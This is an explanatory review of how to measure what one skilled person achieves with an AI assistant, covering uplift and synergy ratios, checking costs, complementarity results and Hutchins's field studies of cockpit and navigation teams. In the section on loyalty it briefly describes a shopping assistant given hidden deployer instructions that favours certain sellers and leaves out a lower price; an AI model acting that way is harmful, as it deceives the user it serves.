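# Measuring what one skilled person can do with a loyal AI assistant

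## What is being measured when a person works with an AI

Research on human–AI performance compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Some studies also test the AI alone. The case of a single skilled person with exclusive use of an AI assistant matters particularly to AI governance. For example, an analyst who follows a foreign country's arms industry might leave the assistant a list of questions in the evening. Overnight the assistant, working only for the analyst, searches several thousand customs records, drafts twelve short notes and checks the figures in each against the records. In the morning the analyst discards eight of the notes, corrects three and bases the day's report on the remaining one. Working alone, the analyst would have written a better version of any one note, but would not have written twelve.

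### Why testing each half is not enough

Many published figures on AI capability come from tests of a model by itself. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates models by their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete on their own, measured by how long a human would need. Its suite now has 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person an estimated eight hours or more. Such a rating doesn't measure what a person contributes when working with an AI, such as writing the analyst's questions or throwing out the eight bad notes.

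Testing an AI alone can greatly overstate what people achieve with it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK, who had to name likely conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three language models. A control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group did better than they did. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users often failed to include it in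 their final answer. Testing the models and participants separately would have missed both problems, because they arise in the exchange.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) looked for the same gap on individual questions. They took 396 multiple-choice questions from a standard benchmark and collected answers from people alone, from two models alone, and from people chatting with those models. They then used the separate accuracies of person and model to predict their accuracy together. The predictions correlated with the real results at 0.63 when people used the AI from the start, and at 0.55 when they first answered on their own, so the separate accuracies accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation between questions. The choice of model also mattered less than the solo scores suggested. The stronger model led the weaker by 25 percentage points on its own, but by only 5 to 9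 points when people used them.

Both studies used models from 2024, and newer evidence is more favorable to testing models on their own. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scores 17 current models on teamwork and finds that a public index of general capability explains 85% of the variance in the scores. Someone who only wants to rank assistants can therefore rely mostly on the index. But models of nearly equal capability still differed widely in teamwork, and Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest index value, came fourth. A ranking of assistants also doesn't show how well a particular person will perform with one of them.

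Testing a person alone does not measure how well they work with an AI, because skill at a task differs from skill at doing it with an AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, had 667 people solve reasoning problems with and without AI and estimated both abilities. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which reviews their analysis, a statistical model with two separate traits outperformed a model with one by about five standard errors. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else does and doesn't know, predicted skill with the AI but not skill at working alone. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports something similar from a pilot study on a prediction market. Most people either deferred to the AI or used it to confirm a guess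 they had already made. The minority who did better stood out for perspective-taking, intellectual humility and curiosity, but not for raw cognitive ability. Ming calls the result preliminary, but it is consistent with the larger study.

*Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that solo tests and team tests measure different things, and that judging misuse from the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. In the medical trial, the models alone did far better than the people using them, so testing only the models would have overestimated what those people could do with them. Whether testing the AI alone gives too low or too high an estimate probably depends a good deal on who is using it.

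### The terms

The *operator* is the one person who directs the AI assistant and decides what to do with its output. The operator and the assistant together are the *pair*, whose capability is being measured.

An assistant is *weak but tireless* if it does worse than the operator on any single attempt at the task but can make many attempts at low cost and without fatigue. The analyst's assistant fits this definition because most of its notes were no good, but it wrote them all in one night.

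A *loyal* assistant pursues its operator's instructions and goals and no one else's. *AI loyalty* (2020) argued for assistants that put the user's interests first, so long as what the user asks is legal. Commercial assistants may fall short of this, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes two ways. A developer can train its own notion of harmlessness into the system, which may override what the user wants. A company deploying the system can also add instructions that the user never sees, so that a shopping assistant, for example, favours certain sellers and leaves out a lower price. Loyalty is therefore a matter of degree. It also affects measurement, because a trial counts an assistant's refusals as lack of ability.

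*Uplift* is how much access to an AI changes what a person can do, compared with ordinary tools such as web search. Comparing the AI with an analyst who has no internet access would exaggerate any assistant's benefit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents how organisations use the word differently. RAND, an American research institute, applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the British government's AI institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. Despite its name, uplift can be negative, as it was when people in the medical trial tried to name conditions.

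*Augmentation* means that the pair does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same distinction. It matters in practice because Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled hundreds of experiments and found augmentation on average but no synergy.

### Two ratios

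Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn these terms into numbers. The *uplift ratio* compares the pair with the person, and the *synergy ratio* compares the pair with whichever of the two does better alone:

U = pair / human

S = pair / max(human, AI)

U above 1 means augmentation, and S above 1 means synergy. Invented scores on a task marked out of 100 show how the ratios work.

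| Person alone | AI alone | Pair | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 60 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 70 | 60 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 30 | 20 | infinite | 0.67 |

With an AI that scores 25 alone, the pair does better than either member would alone. If the AI scores 70 instead, U stays at 1.5 because the person still gains as much as before. But S falls to 0.86, and the person would have got a better result by letting the AI do the task alone.

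When the AI is weaker than the operator, the operator has the larger of the two solo scores, so U and S are equal. This makes results with a weak assistant unusually easy to interpret, because any gain over the person alone is also a gain over the AI alone, and it cannot come from the person merely passing on the AI's answers. Researchers still have to test the AI alone to know that it is the weaker of the two.

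If the person alone scores zero, U is infinite because its denominator is zero. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the AI has enabled someone to do a task they could not do alone. The flag is useful but crude, because U is infinite whether the pair scores 1 or 100. It is also infinite in the bottom row of the table, where the person lowers the AI's score from 30 to 20. A zero may also be luck in a small sample. If none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could still be about one in four.

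When a skilled operator working alone scores zero, the reason will usually be lack of time. No analyst can read several thousand customs records in a few hours, so an analyst working alone to that deadline scores zero, even one who would read them better than the assistant if given a year. A value of U therefore means little unless it is reported with the time allowed.

A maximum score also limits how large the ratio can be. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues favour the ratio partly because it has no units, which lets them compare results across tasks. But an operator who scores 90 out of 100 alone can never have a U above 1.11, however good the assistant, while a beginner who scores 10 can reach a U of 10. Experts will therefore seem to gain little on such a test, and the maximum score may be the reason.

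### Where an assistant is still weak

By December 2026, "weak" has become an odd word for AI. The strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They are more capable than many operators on work that needs only a keyboard and a full written brief. But weakness is relative to the operator and the task, and the word still fits in two broad situations.

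One is the small model on the operator's own computer. *Meta's latest AI model wants to live on your PC* (Oberoi, 2026) describes Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that runs on a laptop and can write code, use tools and recover from errors in multi-step work. Models this small trail the leading ones. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that a single gaming graphics card could run models equal to the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. For downloadable models in general, including those far too big for a laptop, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 4 months in May 2026, and of 6 to 7 months for cyber skills in October.

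Small size is an unreliable sign that a model is weak. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, which runs on Willison's laptop, matched GPT-5.6 Luna, presumably a much larger system, on a widely used intelligence index. Other small models score far lower. In November Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm that publishes the index, gave the small open model Inkling 2 Mini a score of 20. Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 57.6 a month earlier. An experimenter who wants a weak assistant therefore has to test how well the model does the task being studied.

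Local models also come closer to full loyalty. With a cloud service, the operator has to trust a company with every query, and that company can slip in its own instructions. A model on the operator's machine removes both problems, although it keeps the values its developer trained into it. So an operator may have reason to accept a weaker assistant for more loyalty.

The other situation is work that a model cannot do, however capable it is, because it lacks hands, context or access. The analyst may have a source who will talk only in person, or need a paper archive that nobody has scanned. The analyst may also know, without having written it down, which minister distrusts which ministry. A model that would beat the analyst in any written exam could still score close to zero on the whole assignment if it worked alone. An assistant can therefore be strong at drafting but weak at the whole job,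 and a trial that tests only drafting will put it in the wrong category.

### Three questions that trials merge

A result such as U = 1.5 may refer to the average user, the most skilled user, or, read loosely, the number of people the pair replaces. These three can differ greatly.

Suppose ten analysts each finish ten notes a week. With an assistant, nine of them still finish ten and one finishes thirty. The average rises to twelve, which gives a U of 1.2, while the tenth analyst has a U of 3. An employer buying software for the whole office wants the average, but anyone who wants to know what one determined person could do needs the tenth analyst's figure, which the average hides. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues make this contrast for harmful tasks, where the concern is the worst case, though most research on collaboration has studied typical users.

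The most skilled user's gain can also be smaller than the average. Riedl and Weidmann found that people of lower ability gained most from AI, while people of high ability still did best overall. If that holds elsewhere, an average for ordinary users will overstate an expert's gain and understate the expert's performance with AI. "Most skilled" is also ambiguous, because skill at the task and skill with AI are separate traits. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers define participants by both their expertise in the work and their experience with AI. A trial of senior professionals who have barely used an AI assistant may well fail to show the best that a person and an AI can do together.

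The number of people a pair replaces is its *headcount equivalent*, the size of an unaided human team that performs as well as the pair on the same work. It matters politically because someone who needs fewer helpers also needs the consent of fewer people. U does not measure it, because a team's score rarely rises in proportion to its size. Suppose an analyst alone scores 40, two analysts together score 48, and five score 60. A pair that scores 60 then does the work of five analysts, even though its score is only one and a half times that of the analyst alone. Reading customs records divides cleanly between people, so a pair that reads three times as many as one person may well replace three people. If the assignment depends on one good idea, a team of ten might never reach 60, and no headcount would match the pair.

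## Theory: when a weak but tireless helper adds to a skilled person

An assistant that usually fails can still help an operator who recognises its occasional successes. The benefit depends on how accurately and quickly the operator can tell good work from bad. A simple mathematical model makes both points precise. Its numbers are illustrative, not experimental results.

### Many attempts and one checker

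Suppose the assistant makes n attempts at a task, and each is good with probability p whatever happened to the others. The probability that at least one is good is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05, a single attempt will probably fail, but 100 attempts have a 99.4% chance of including at least one success, and they include five on average.

The operator still has to find them. An operator who accepts 90% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones will, from a typical hundred, keep 4.5 good ones and 9.5 bad ones. Only 32% of the accepted work is then good. If the operator accepts just 1% of bad attempts, about one gets through, and 83% of the accepted work is good. Writing g for the rate at which the operator accepts good attempts and b for the rate for bad ones,

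share of accepted work that is good = pg / (pg + (1 − p)b)

This formula does not include the number of attempts. More attempts make the operator more likely to find something to accept, but they don't make the accepted work more reliable. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the same ceiling for software that generates many answers and submits one that has passed a check.

The pair does better than the operator alone only if the share of accepted attempts that are correct is higher than the operator's own success rate. Suppose the operator succeeds 60% of the time alone and, when working with the assistant, submits a random one of the attempts they accepted. An operator who accepts 10% of bad attempts drops from 60% to 32%, an uplift ratio of about 0.5. One who accepts 1% rises to a little over 80%, a ratio of about 1.4. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*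 (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) applies the same test to two models. If the strong model's first answer is right more often than the weak model's answers that pass the check, the weak model can't catch up with any number of attempts.

The operator's skill matters mostly for rejecting bad work that looks good. Learning to accept every good attempt would raise the 32% figure to only 34%. An assistant twice as good, with p = 0.10, would raise it to 50%. Cutting b, the chance that the operator accepts a bad attempt, from 10% to 1% would raise it to 83%.

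A weak assistant's bad work may be easier to reject. On a set of programming problems, Iyengar found that wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, passed the basic tests 1.5% of the time, compared with 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. Software did the checking, so it's uncertain whether people would show the same pattern.

Harder tasks are riskier than the averages suggest, because a larger share of the accepted work is bad. If only one attempt in 200 is good, and the careful operator still accepts 1% of bad work, then 31% of the accepted work is good, compared with 83% on the easier task. The operator also reads an average of 69 attempts before accepting one, up from 18. Having to read many attempts before finding an acceptable one is therefore a reason to distrust it. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that in mathematical reasoning, the more attempts a model needed before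 one passed the check, the more likely the pass was a mistake. This effect also helps explain why Stroebl and colleagues, after penalizing wrong answers, found that the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty was large enough, the best number for some weak models was zero.

### The cost of checking

At three minutes each, 100 checks take five hours. If the operator could do the job alone in four hours, using the assistant adds an hour.

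An operator who needs only one good result can stop at the first acceptable attempt. The careful operator then makes 18 checks on average, which takes 55 minutes. This saves a lot of time, but only because the checks are quick. At 13 minutes a check, the operator would spend the full four hours and save nothing. So with an assistant that succeeds one time in twenty, checking an attempt has to be about 18 times faster than doing the job just to break even.

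Much professional work is far from that. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations and modelled an expert who asks an AI for a draft, reviews it, asks again if necessary, and finally does the work alone if no draft is good enough. Lijo (2026) reanalysed the figures in *Counting the Bandages* and reported that an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. Reviewing every draft therefore limits the speed-up from GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, to about 3.6 times, even if every draft is perfect. *GDPval* originally estimated speed-ups of only 1.12 to 1.39 times. At those review times, an expert whose assistant succeeds once in twenty attempts would spend about 36 hours reviewing to get one good draft of a task that takes under seven hours to do alone. Even with flawless reviewing, the assistant would have to succeed more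 than about one time in four to save any time.

How long should each check take? Lijo treats checking as a search, in which the chance of not yet having found an error shrinks steadily with time. In one worked example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to fix, and 10 hours to put right if it gets through. The best checking time in minutes is then

5 × ln(q / 0.0085)

where q is the share of drafts with an error. Below an error rate of 0.85%, checking isn't worth the time. Above it, an operator who checks for the best length of time lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts, however good or bad the assistant is. A better assistant saves time, since cutting q from 10% to 1% saves about 11.5 minutes a draft, but the finished work contains just as many errors. Making errors easier to find, for example by having the assistant cite the customs record behind each figure, improves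 the finished work as well.

By the same calculation, someone who believes the assistant is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, though not on people. When the true error rate was 30%, reviewers who knew it let no wrong figures through, while those told it was 3% let one through in 22.5% of briefs.

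### Skill at checking and skill at doing

A skilled operator is usually good at both doing the work and judging it, but the two abilities have different effects once an assistant is available. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who differ in both. Depending on the combination, a worker's best option is to do the job by hand, delegate and check, or delegate without checking. A slight difference in checking ability can change which option is best. Workers who check well produce better results with AI, while some who check badly produce worse results than before but still rationally delegate because it saves effort.

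Their formula for someone who delegates everything is easy to follow:

success = AI + (1 − AI) × caught × person

Here "AI" and "person" are the two solo success rates, and "caught" is the share of the AI's errors that the person notices and redoes by hand. Suppose the person succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Delegating without checking lowers the success rate by ten points, and the person has to catch 38% of the AI's errors to get back to 75%.

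Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with a clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The clinician alone got 17 fully right, and the AI alone got 14. With the AI's output, the clinician got 15 right and took about a third less time. By the formula, the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors and would have needed to catch 28% to match working alone. A difference of two X-rays is too small to prove anything about the clinician, but the example illustrates the case at issue here, in which a person with a weaker assistant works faster and does slightly worse.

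The harm in this model comes from a conflict of interest. An employee saves effort by skipping checks, while the employer bears most of the consequences of the errors. If the operator bears all the consequences, the conflict disappears, and a rational operator can't be made worse off by having the assistant, because they can always ignore it. So one operator working on their own account is in a better position than an office. This conclusion assumes that the operator knows how good the assistant is. When Huang and colleagues let workers overestimate the AI, the workers again delegated too much.

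### When a machine can do the checking

If a quick automatic check accepts all good work and rejects all bad work, nobody has to read the 100 attempts. An assistant that succeeds on 5% of single attempts then succeeds 99.4% of the time by itself when given 100. A proof checker, which verifies every step of a mathematical proof, comes close to this ideal. Stroebl and colleagues treat it as the exception to their limit because it never passes a wrong proof. In chess, too, a computer can evaluate a proposed move in seconds.

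*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the effect with a small model of about a billion parameters on school mathematics problems. A single attempt succeeded 20.9% of the time. Choosing from 32 attempts with a perfect check raised the success rate to 77.2%. Reversing 10% of the check's verdicts at random lowered it to 53.1%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 28.7%, which removed most of the gain from repeated attempts.

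An automatic check also changes which assistants count as weak. With a perfect check, the AI alone may outscore the operator, who then has little to add. An AI-alone test that leaves out the check would attribute gains from the check to the operator. The operator is most valuable where good work is quick to recognise but hard to define in a program, as when judging whether a note on a foreign ministry is plausible.

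### The bottleneck

Even flawless help speeds up only the part of a job that the operator delegates. If s is the share of the operator's time that the assistant can take over, and k is how many times faster that share gets done, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With s = 0.6, an assistant that is three times faster makes the whole job 1.7 times faster, and one that is ten times faster makes it 2.2 times faster. No assistant can make the job more than 2.5 times faster, because the other 40% takes as long as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) uses it to warn against hasty forecasts in chip design, showing that speeding up a fifth of the work twentyfold makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster.

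For a weak assistant, the formula overstates the gain because it leaves out the time spent checking the delegated work. If checking takes a further 20% of the original job, the ceiling at s = 0.6 falls from 2.5 to 1.7. If it takes 60%, there is no gain. When the assistant works overnight while the operator sleeps, k hardly matters, because the operator's own hours set the limit. When both work at the same time, the operator can check early attempts while the assistant makes later ones, which finishes the job sooner but doesn't reduce the operator's work.

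Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, extends the argument to large projects. The person has to say what is wanted, split up the work, check it and correct it, and each task grows with the size of the project. In Liang's simulation, the person needed 1.05 units of effort per decision when the assistant could guess none of their intentions, and 0.06 when it guessed 99% of them. Even then, doubling the project doubled the person's effort. Liang concedes that the model largely assumes effort grows in proportion to project size. That assumption fails if automatic tests replace inspection, or if the assistant learns quickly during the job.

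Liang credits the computer scientist John Gustafson with a more hopeful way to use the same arithmetic, in which the operator takes on a bigger job in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. An analyst who used to sample fifty customs records can have the assistant search them all. But this helps only if the results are short enough to check. If the search returns three suspicious shipments, the analyst has gained a great deal, but three thousand would be too many to check in a morning. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says of software teams, people can't review more just because their agents produce more.

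### When two judgements beat one

So far, the assistant has supplied attempts and the operator has picked among them. In other work, each gives one answer to the same question, such as whether a shipment contains missile parts, and the operator decides which answer to accept. An assistant that is less accurate overall than the operator can still help, but their overall accuracies aren't enough to predict whether it will.

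Suppose that out of 100 yes-or-no questions the operator alone gets 80 right and the assistant 60. Two very different situations fit those scores.

| | Both right | Only operator right | Only assistant right | Both wrong | Most the pair could get right by choosing between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping knowledge | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Different knowledge | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

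If the assistant knows only what the operator already knows, it adds nothing, and the pair loses a point each time the operator defers to it. When their knowledge differs, the pair could in principle get everything right, but they disagree on 60 questions. An operator who settled these by tossing a coin would finish with about 70, which is worse than the 80 they would score alone. To beat 80, the operator has to choose correctly on more than 40 of the 60.

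*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives exact conditions for synergy between a person and an AI. Human Correction holds if, among the cases where the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more than half the time. Algorithmic Correction holds if, among the cases where the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the person is wrong more than half the time. If the final decision always follows the shared answer when the two agree, the pair achieves synergy if and only if both conditions hold.

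When the person is more accurate than the assistant, Algorithmic Correction is enough by itself for the assistant to help. The assistant only has to change the person's mind for the better more often than for the worse. This is nearly true by definition, but it gives researchers something to count. In one of seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctors rated the severity of ulcerative colitis from video. The doctors alone were right 83% of the time and the AI 80%. Adopting the AI's answer fixed 174 mistakes and introduced 141, and the doctors' final accuracy was 84%.

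Synergy appeared in three of the seven datasets. The doctors were at least slightly more accurate than the AI in all three, and less accurate in the other four. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which people working with a strong AI fail to catch the cases it gets wrong. Seven datasets is a small sample, and several used a simulated AI, but the results suggest that synergy may be easier to achieve with a weaker assistant.

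Two earlier results show why no general recipe can guarantee that the pair will do better than the operator alone. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) divides cases into types and assumes that on each type the pair does no better than its better member. If the operator is better on every type, the pair can't beat the operator. Even when their strengths differ, the operator has to trust the right one on each type. In the paper's examples, the operator's average error is always 0.75 and the algorithm's 0.5, but the pair's error is 0.79, 0.53 or 0.45. The pair does worst when the operator relies on their own judgement in the cases they handle badly. It does best when the two have sharply different strengths and the operator mostly trusts whichever is better.

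In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) assume that both partners give calibrated probabilities, meaning that when either says 90%, the answer is yes nine times in ten. They prove that any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a decision will in some settings do worse than the less accurate partner, unless it always follows the same partner except when the other is certain. Averaging the probabilities can therefore fail, and so can trusting whoever is more confident. For example, an assistant may be right in 90 of the 100 cases where it says 90%, while the operator disagrees in exactly the ten where it's wrong. The assistant's confidence is then no guide to who is right when they disagree.

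These results about blending two opinions seem to leave little room for an assistant that is worse than the operator at everything. They don't apply to the attempt-and-check model, where the operator picks from many attempts and may recognise a good solution that they would not have produced. A weaker assistant can therefore contribute by making many attempts or by having different knowledge. A loyal assistant shares its operator's goals but need not share their blind spots, although one trained to imitate its operator closely might. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* makes the general point that partners that duplicate each other supply only redundant information.

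### What the model leaves out

The 99.4% figure holds only if attempts fail independently, which is rarely true. Suppose the assistant's 5% average comes from a 10% success rate on half of all tasks and zero on the rest. A hundred attempts at each task would then succeed on only half the tasks. Iyengar measured this effect with a small model that solved 27% of mathematics problems per attempt. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

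AI judges also tend to make the same errors when checking answers. When eight of them marked wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems, a third of the answers were accepted by at least six judges. Adding judges didn't help with those problems, though it did with a set of difficult science questions. An operator who uses a second AI to check the first one's work may therefore get less protection than they would expect from the number of checks.

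In the model, the operator's hundredth check is also as reliable as the first. But people tire, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that checking weakens under time pressure and mental load. If the careful operator accepts 1% of bad attempts in the first half of the pile and 5% in the second, the share of accepted work that is good across the whole pile falls from 83% to 61%. People also tend to miss rare things when searching for them. Errors are rare when the assistant is strong, but good attempts are rare when it is weak, so a tired operator may throw out the only useful note in a weak assistant's pile.

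Learning could push the results the other way. An operator who works with one assistant every day learns which questions it gets wrong, and Peng and colleagues point to this experience as a way around their theorem. The assistant may also improve if it keeps the operator's corrections. Liang names learning during a task as the most likely way for the bottleneck argument to fail. But an operator who stops doing the work by hand may slowly lose the judgement needed to check the assistant's work.

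## Field observation: how teams and their instruments think together

The model of checking and delegation takes the operator's error rates as given, so it doesn't explain where in a job errors arise or why one person notices a mistake that another misses. Researchers can find that out by watching people work. Some of the most detailed observations are in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) by Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist who studied navigation teams on US Navy ships in the 1980s and also flew as an observer in airline cockpits. The crews relied on instruments, printed tables and colleagues for much of their remembering and calculating, so his methods also apply to an operator with an AI assistant.

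### The method

Hutchins treated a whole navigation team, with its charts and instruments, as the thing that thinks, whereas psychologists usually study one person at a time and use experiments to infer what happens inside the head. Hutchins's approach became known as *distributed cognition*, the view that a system of people and instruments can remember, compute and decide, and that researchers should study those activities in the system as a whole.

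One advantage is that much of the information is in plain view. The researcher lists every place that holds a given piece of information, such as a dial, a logbook or a spoken sentence, and traces how people copy or change it on its way to a decision. The researcher only then asks what each person must have had in mind for the next step to work.

Hutchins argued that groups have abilities that nobody could predict from knowing the members individually. In a simulation of communities of small neural networks, more communication between members sometimes gave worse results. One plausible reason is that people who talk constantly come to share mistakes.

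### How a cockpit keeps track of its landing speeds

An airliner's wing works best in fast flight. The crew has to slow down to land, but below a certain speed the wing no longer produces enough lift to hold the aircraft up. To fly safely at lower speeds, the crew enlarges the wing in stages by extending panels called slats and flaps. Each stage has its own minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Extending the panels too late is dangerous, and extending them too early puts a heavy load on them. The crew therefore needs to know several speeds, which vary from flight to flight, during one of its busiest periods.

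*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) follows these numbers through the cockpit of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet with two pilots. One flies while the other handles the radio, checklists and aircraft systems. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when the workload is still light, the second pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a display and opens a booklet of printed cards at the page for that weight. For 122,000 pounds, the card gives a minimum of 227 knots with the panels retracted, 177 with the slats extended and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees as well. The landing speed is 128. The second pilot leaves the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying repeats them. Each pilot then slides four markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of an airspeed dial to those speeds.

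As the aircraft slows, the needle on each dial moves towards the first marker. The pilot flying calls for the next setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the handle. On the final approach, each pilot compares their markers with the other's and with the card. At 500 feet the second pilot calls out something like "plus four, seven down", meaning the aircraft is four knots too fast and descending at 700 feet a minute. The pilot flying hears the speed and can keep looking at other things.

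The markers turn a memory task into a perceptual one. The pilot only has to see whether the needle is close to a marker, rather than recall each speed, read the number under the needle and compare the two. Pilots also use the markers in a way the designers never planned. The orange marker that shows the target speed has a base about ten knots wide, so a pilot can tell whether the aircraft is within five knots of the target by checking whether the needle points at any part of the base. The engineers chose that width to make the marker easy to find without covering more than one of the dial's large tick marks.

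Hutchins objected to calling the markers a memory aid, because they reduce how much the pilots have to remember without improving their memories. The same distinction matters when interpreting an uplift ratio. An operator who produces better work with an assistant may not have become more skilled, and may be doing a different job from the one they would do alone.

The same speeds are on the card, on two dials and probably in two people's memories, but all these copies come from a single reading of the weight. If the second pilot opens the booklet at the wrong page, both dials will be wrong but agree with each other. Comparing the dials catches only copying errors. To catch the wrong page, someone has to compare the weight printed on the card with the weight display a few inches above it. An assistant's work can have the same weakness. If it misreads one customs record, the figures in its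 note, table and summary will all match but be wrong. An evaluator should therefore count how many checks go back to the original source, as well as the total number of checks.

### How a navigation team catches its mistakes

One person can usually navigate a large ship alone, but near a harbour the calculations may be too much, so a team takes over. As Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe in *Review Symposium*, the team usually fixes the ship's position every three minutes. Two people on opposite sides of the ship sight three landmarks and read the bearing of each (its direction in degrees). They report the numbers by intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. A plotter then uses a tool like a protractor to draw each bearing as a line on the chart, and the ship is where the lines cross. Up to ten people take part, and none of them follows the whole process at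 once.

The team always draws three lines to fix the position, although two would be enough. The lines form a small triangle, and a wrong bearing makes it larger, so the plotter can see the error during ordinary work.

Other tools replace a hard step with an easy one, much as the cockpit markers do. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 chapter, gives the example of working out a ship's speed. Navigators measure how many yards the ship has travelled in three minutes and divide by 100, so 1,500 yards means about 15 knots.

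Seifert and Hutchins reported in *Learning from Error* that these teams made a surprisingly large number of mistakes, but team members caught nearly all of them, so the final positions showed little sign of error. In one case, the ship was already west of the harbour at noon when someone asked a novice how far west it could go and still be back in harbour by four o'clock. The novice began marking off four hours of travel from the harbour entrance. A more experienced colleague objected, because the ship would need the whole four hours just to get back from that point.

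Suppose the ship was ten miles out and moving at ten knots. Getting home from there would take one of the four hours, leaving three. The ship could spend half of those going west, so it should turn round 25 miles from the harbour, whereas the novice's method gives 40 miles.

Seifert and Hutchins list four things that a person needs in order to catch an error like this. The person must be able to see the work, know how to do it, be paying attention and look at it from a useful angle. Navy teams are good at the second because novices start by taking bearings and move on to more complex jobs, so whoever receives a number has usually done the job that produces it. The angle matters because people taking bearings often treat them as three digits to read out, while the plotter thinks of them as directions and may notice one that makes no sense.

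A test that scored only the final positions would give this team the same mark as a team that rarely made mistakes. But the two could perform very differently under pressure, because a heavy workload can cause more errors and leave less attention for catching them. To see this weakness in advance, an evaluator has to log how information moves through the work and where errors arise and are corrected. Bean and colleagues could locate the errors in their medical trial because they read conversations as well as final answers.

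A mariner in the gCaptain forum thread *The Technology of Team Navigation* says the account matches practice on US Navy ships from 1972 to 1987, but adds that a second team plotted the position by radar at the same time. A radar plot can expose a mistake in sighting the landmarks that a second copy of the same bearings would repeat.

### What happened when the gyrocompass failed

Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, analysed what one of these teams did when a breakdown disabled the gyrocompass as the ship entered harbour. With a working gyrocompass, the person sighting a landmark can read its true bearing directly. Without one, they can read only the relative bearing, the angle between the landmark and the ship's bow. The team then had to work out each true bearing by adding four numbers:

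true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

The compass heading comes from the ship's magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation corrects for the difference between magnetic north and true north at the ship's location.

Suppose the heading is 100°, the deviation 3° and the variation 14°, and the three landmarks are 40°, 95° and 210° from the bow. The true bearings are then 157°, 212° and 327°. Working out all three separately takes nine additions. Adding the heading, deviation and variation once, to get 117°, and then adding each relative bearing takes five.

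The team took a long time to find the shorter method. The recorder and the plotter shared the arithmetic, and at first they often started with whichever number was at hand. They left deviation out of the first 24 calculations, until they realised that the omission was causing large errors. After the 12th, the plotter could no longer keep up and fetched a calculator. During the 16th, the plotter passed it to the recorder, with instructions about what to add. The calculator made the team neither faster nor more accurate, but it changed how they divided the work. After about 30 calculations, they began to add the first three numbers consistently and reuse the sum, which they started calling "total" during the 42nd.

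Hutchins concluded that the team made some of the changes deliberately, but that the division of mental work emerged as each person adapted to their immediate task. Nobody designed that division, though a designer might well have chosen it. The team was using the solution before any member understood it, so interviews may be a poor way to learn how an operator divides work with an assistant.

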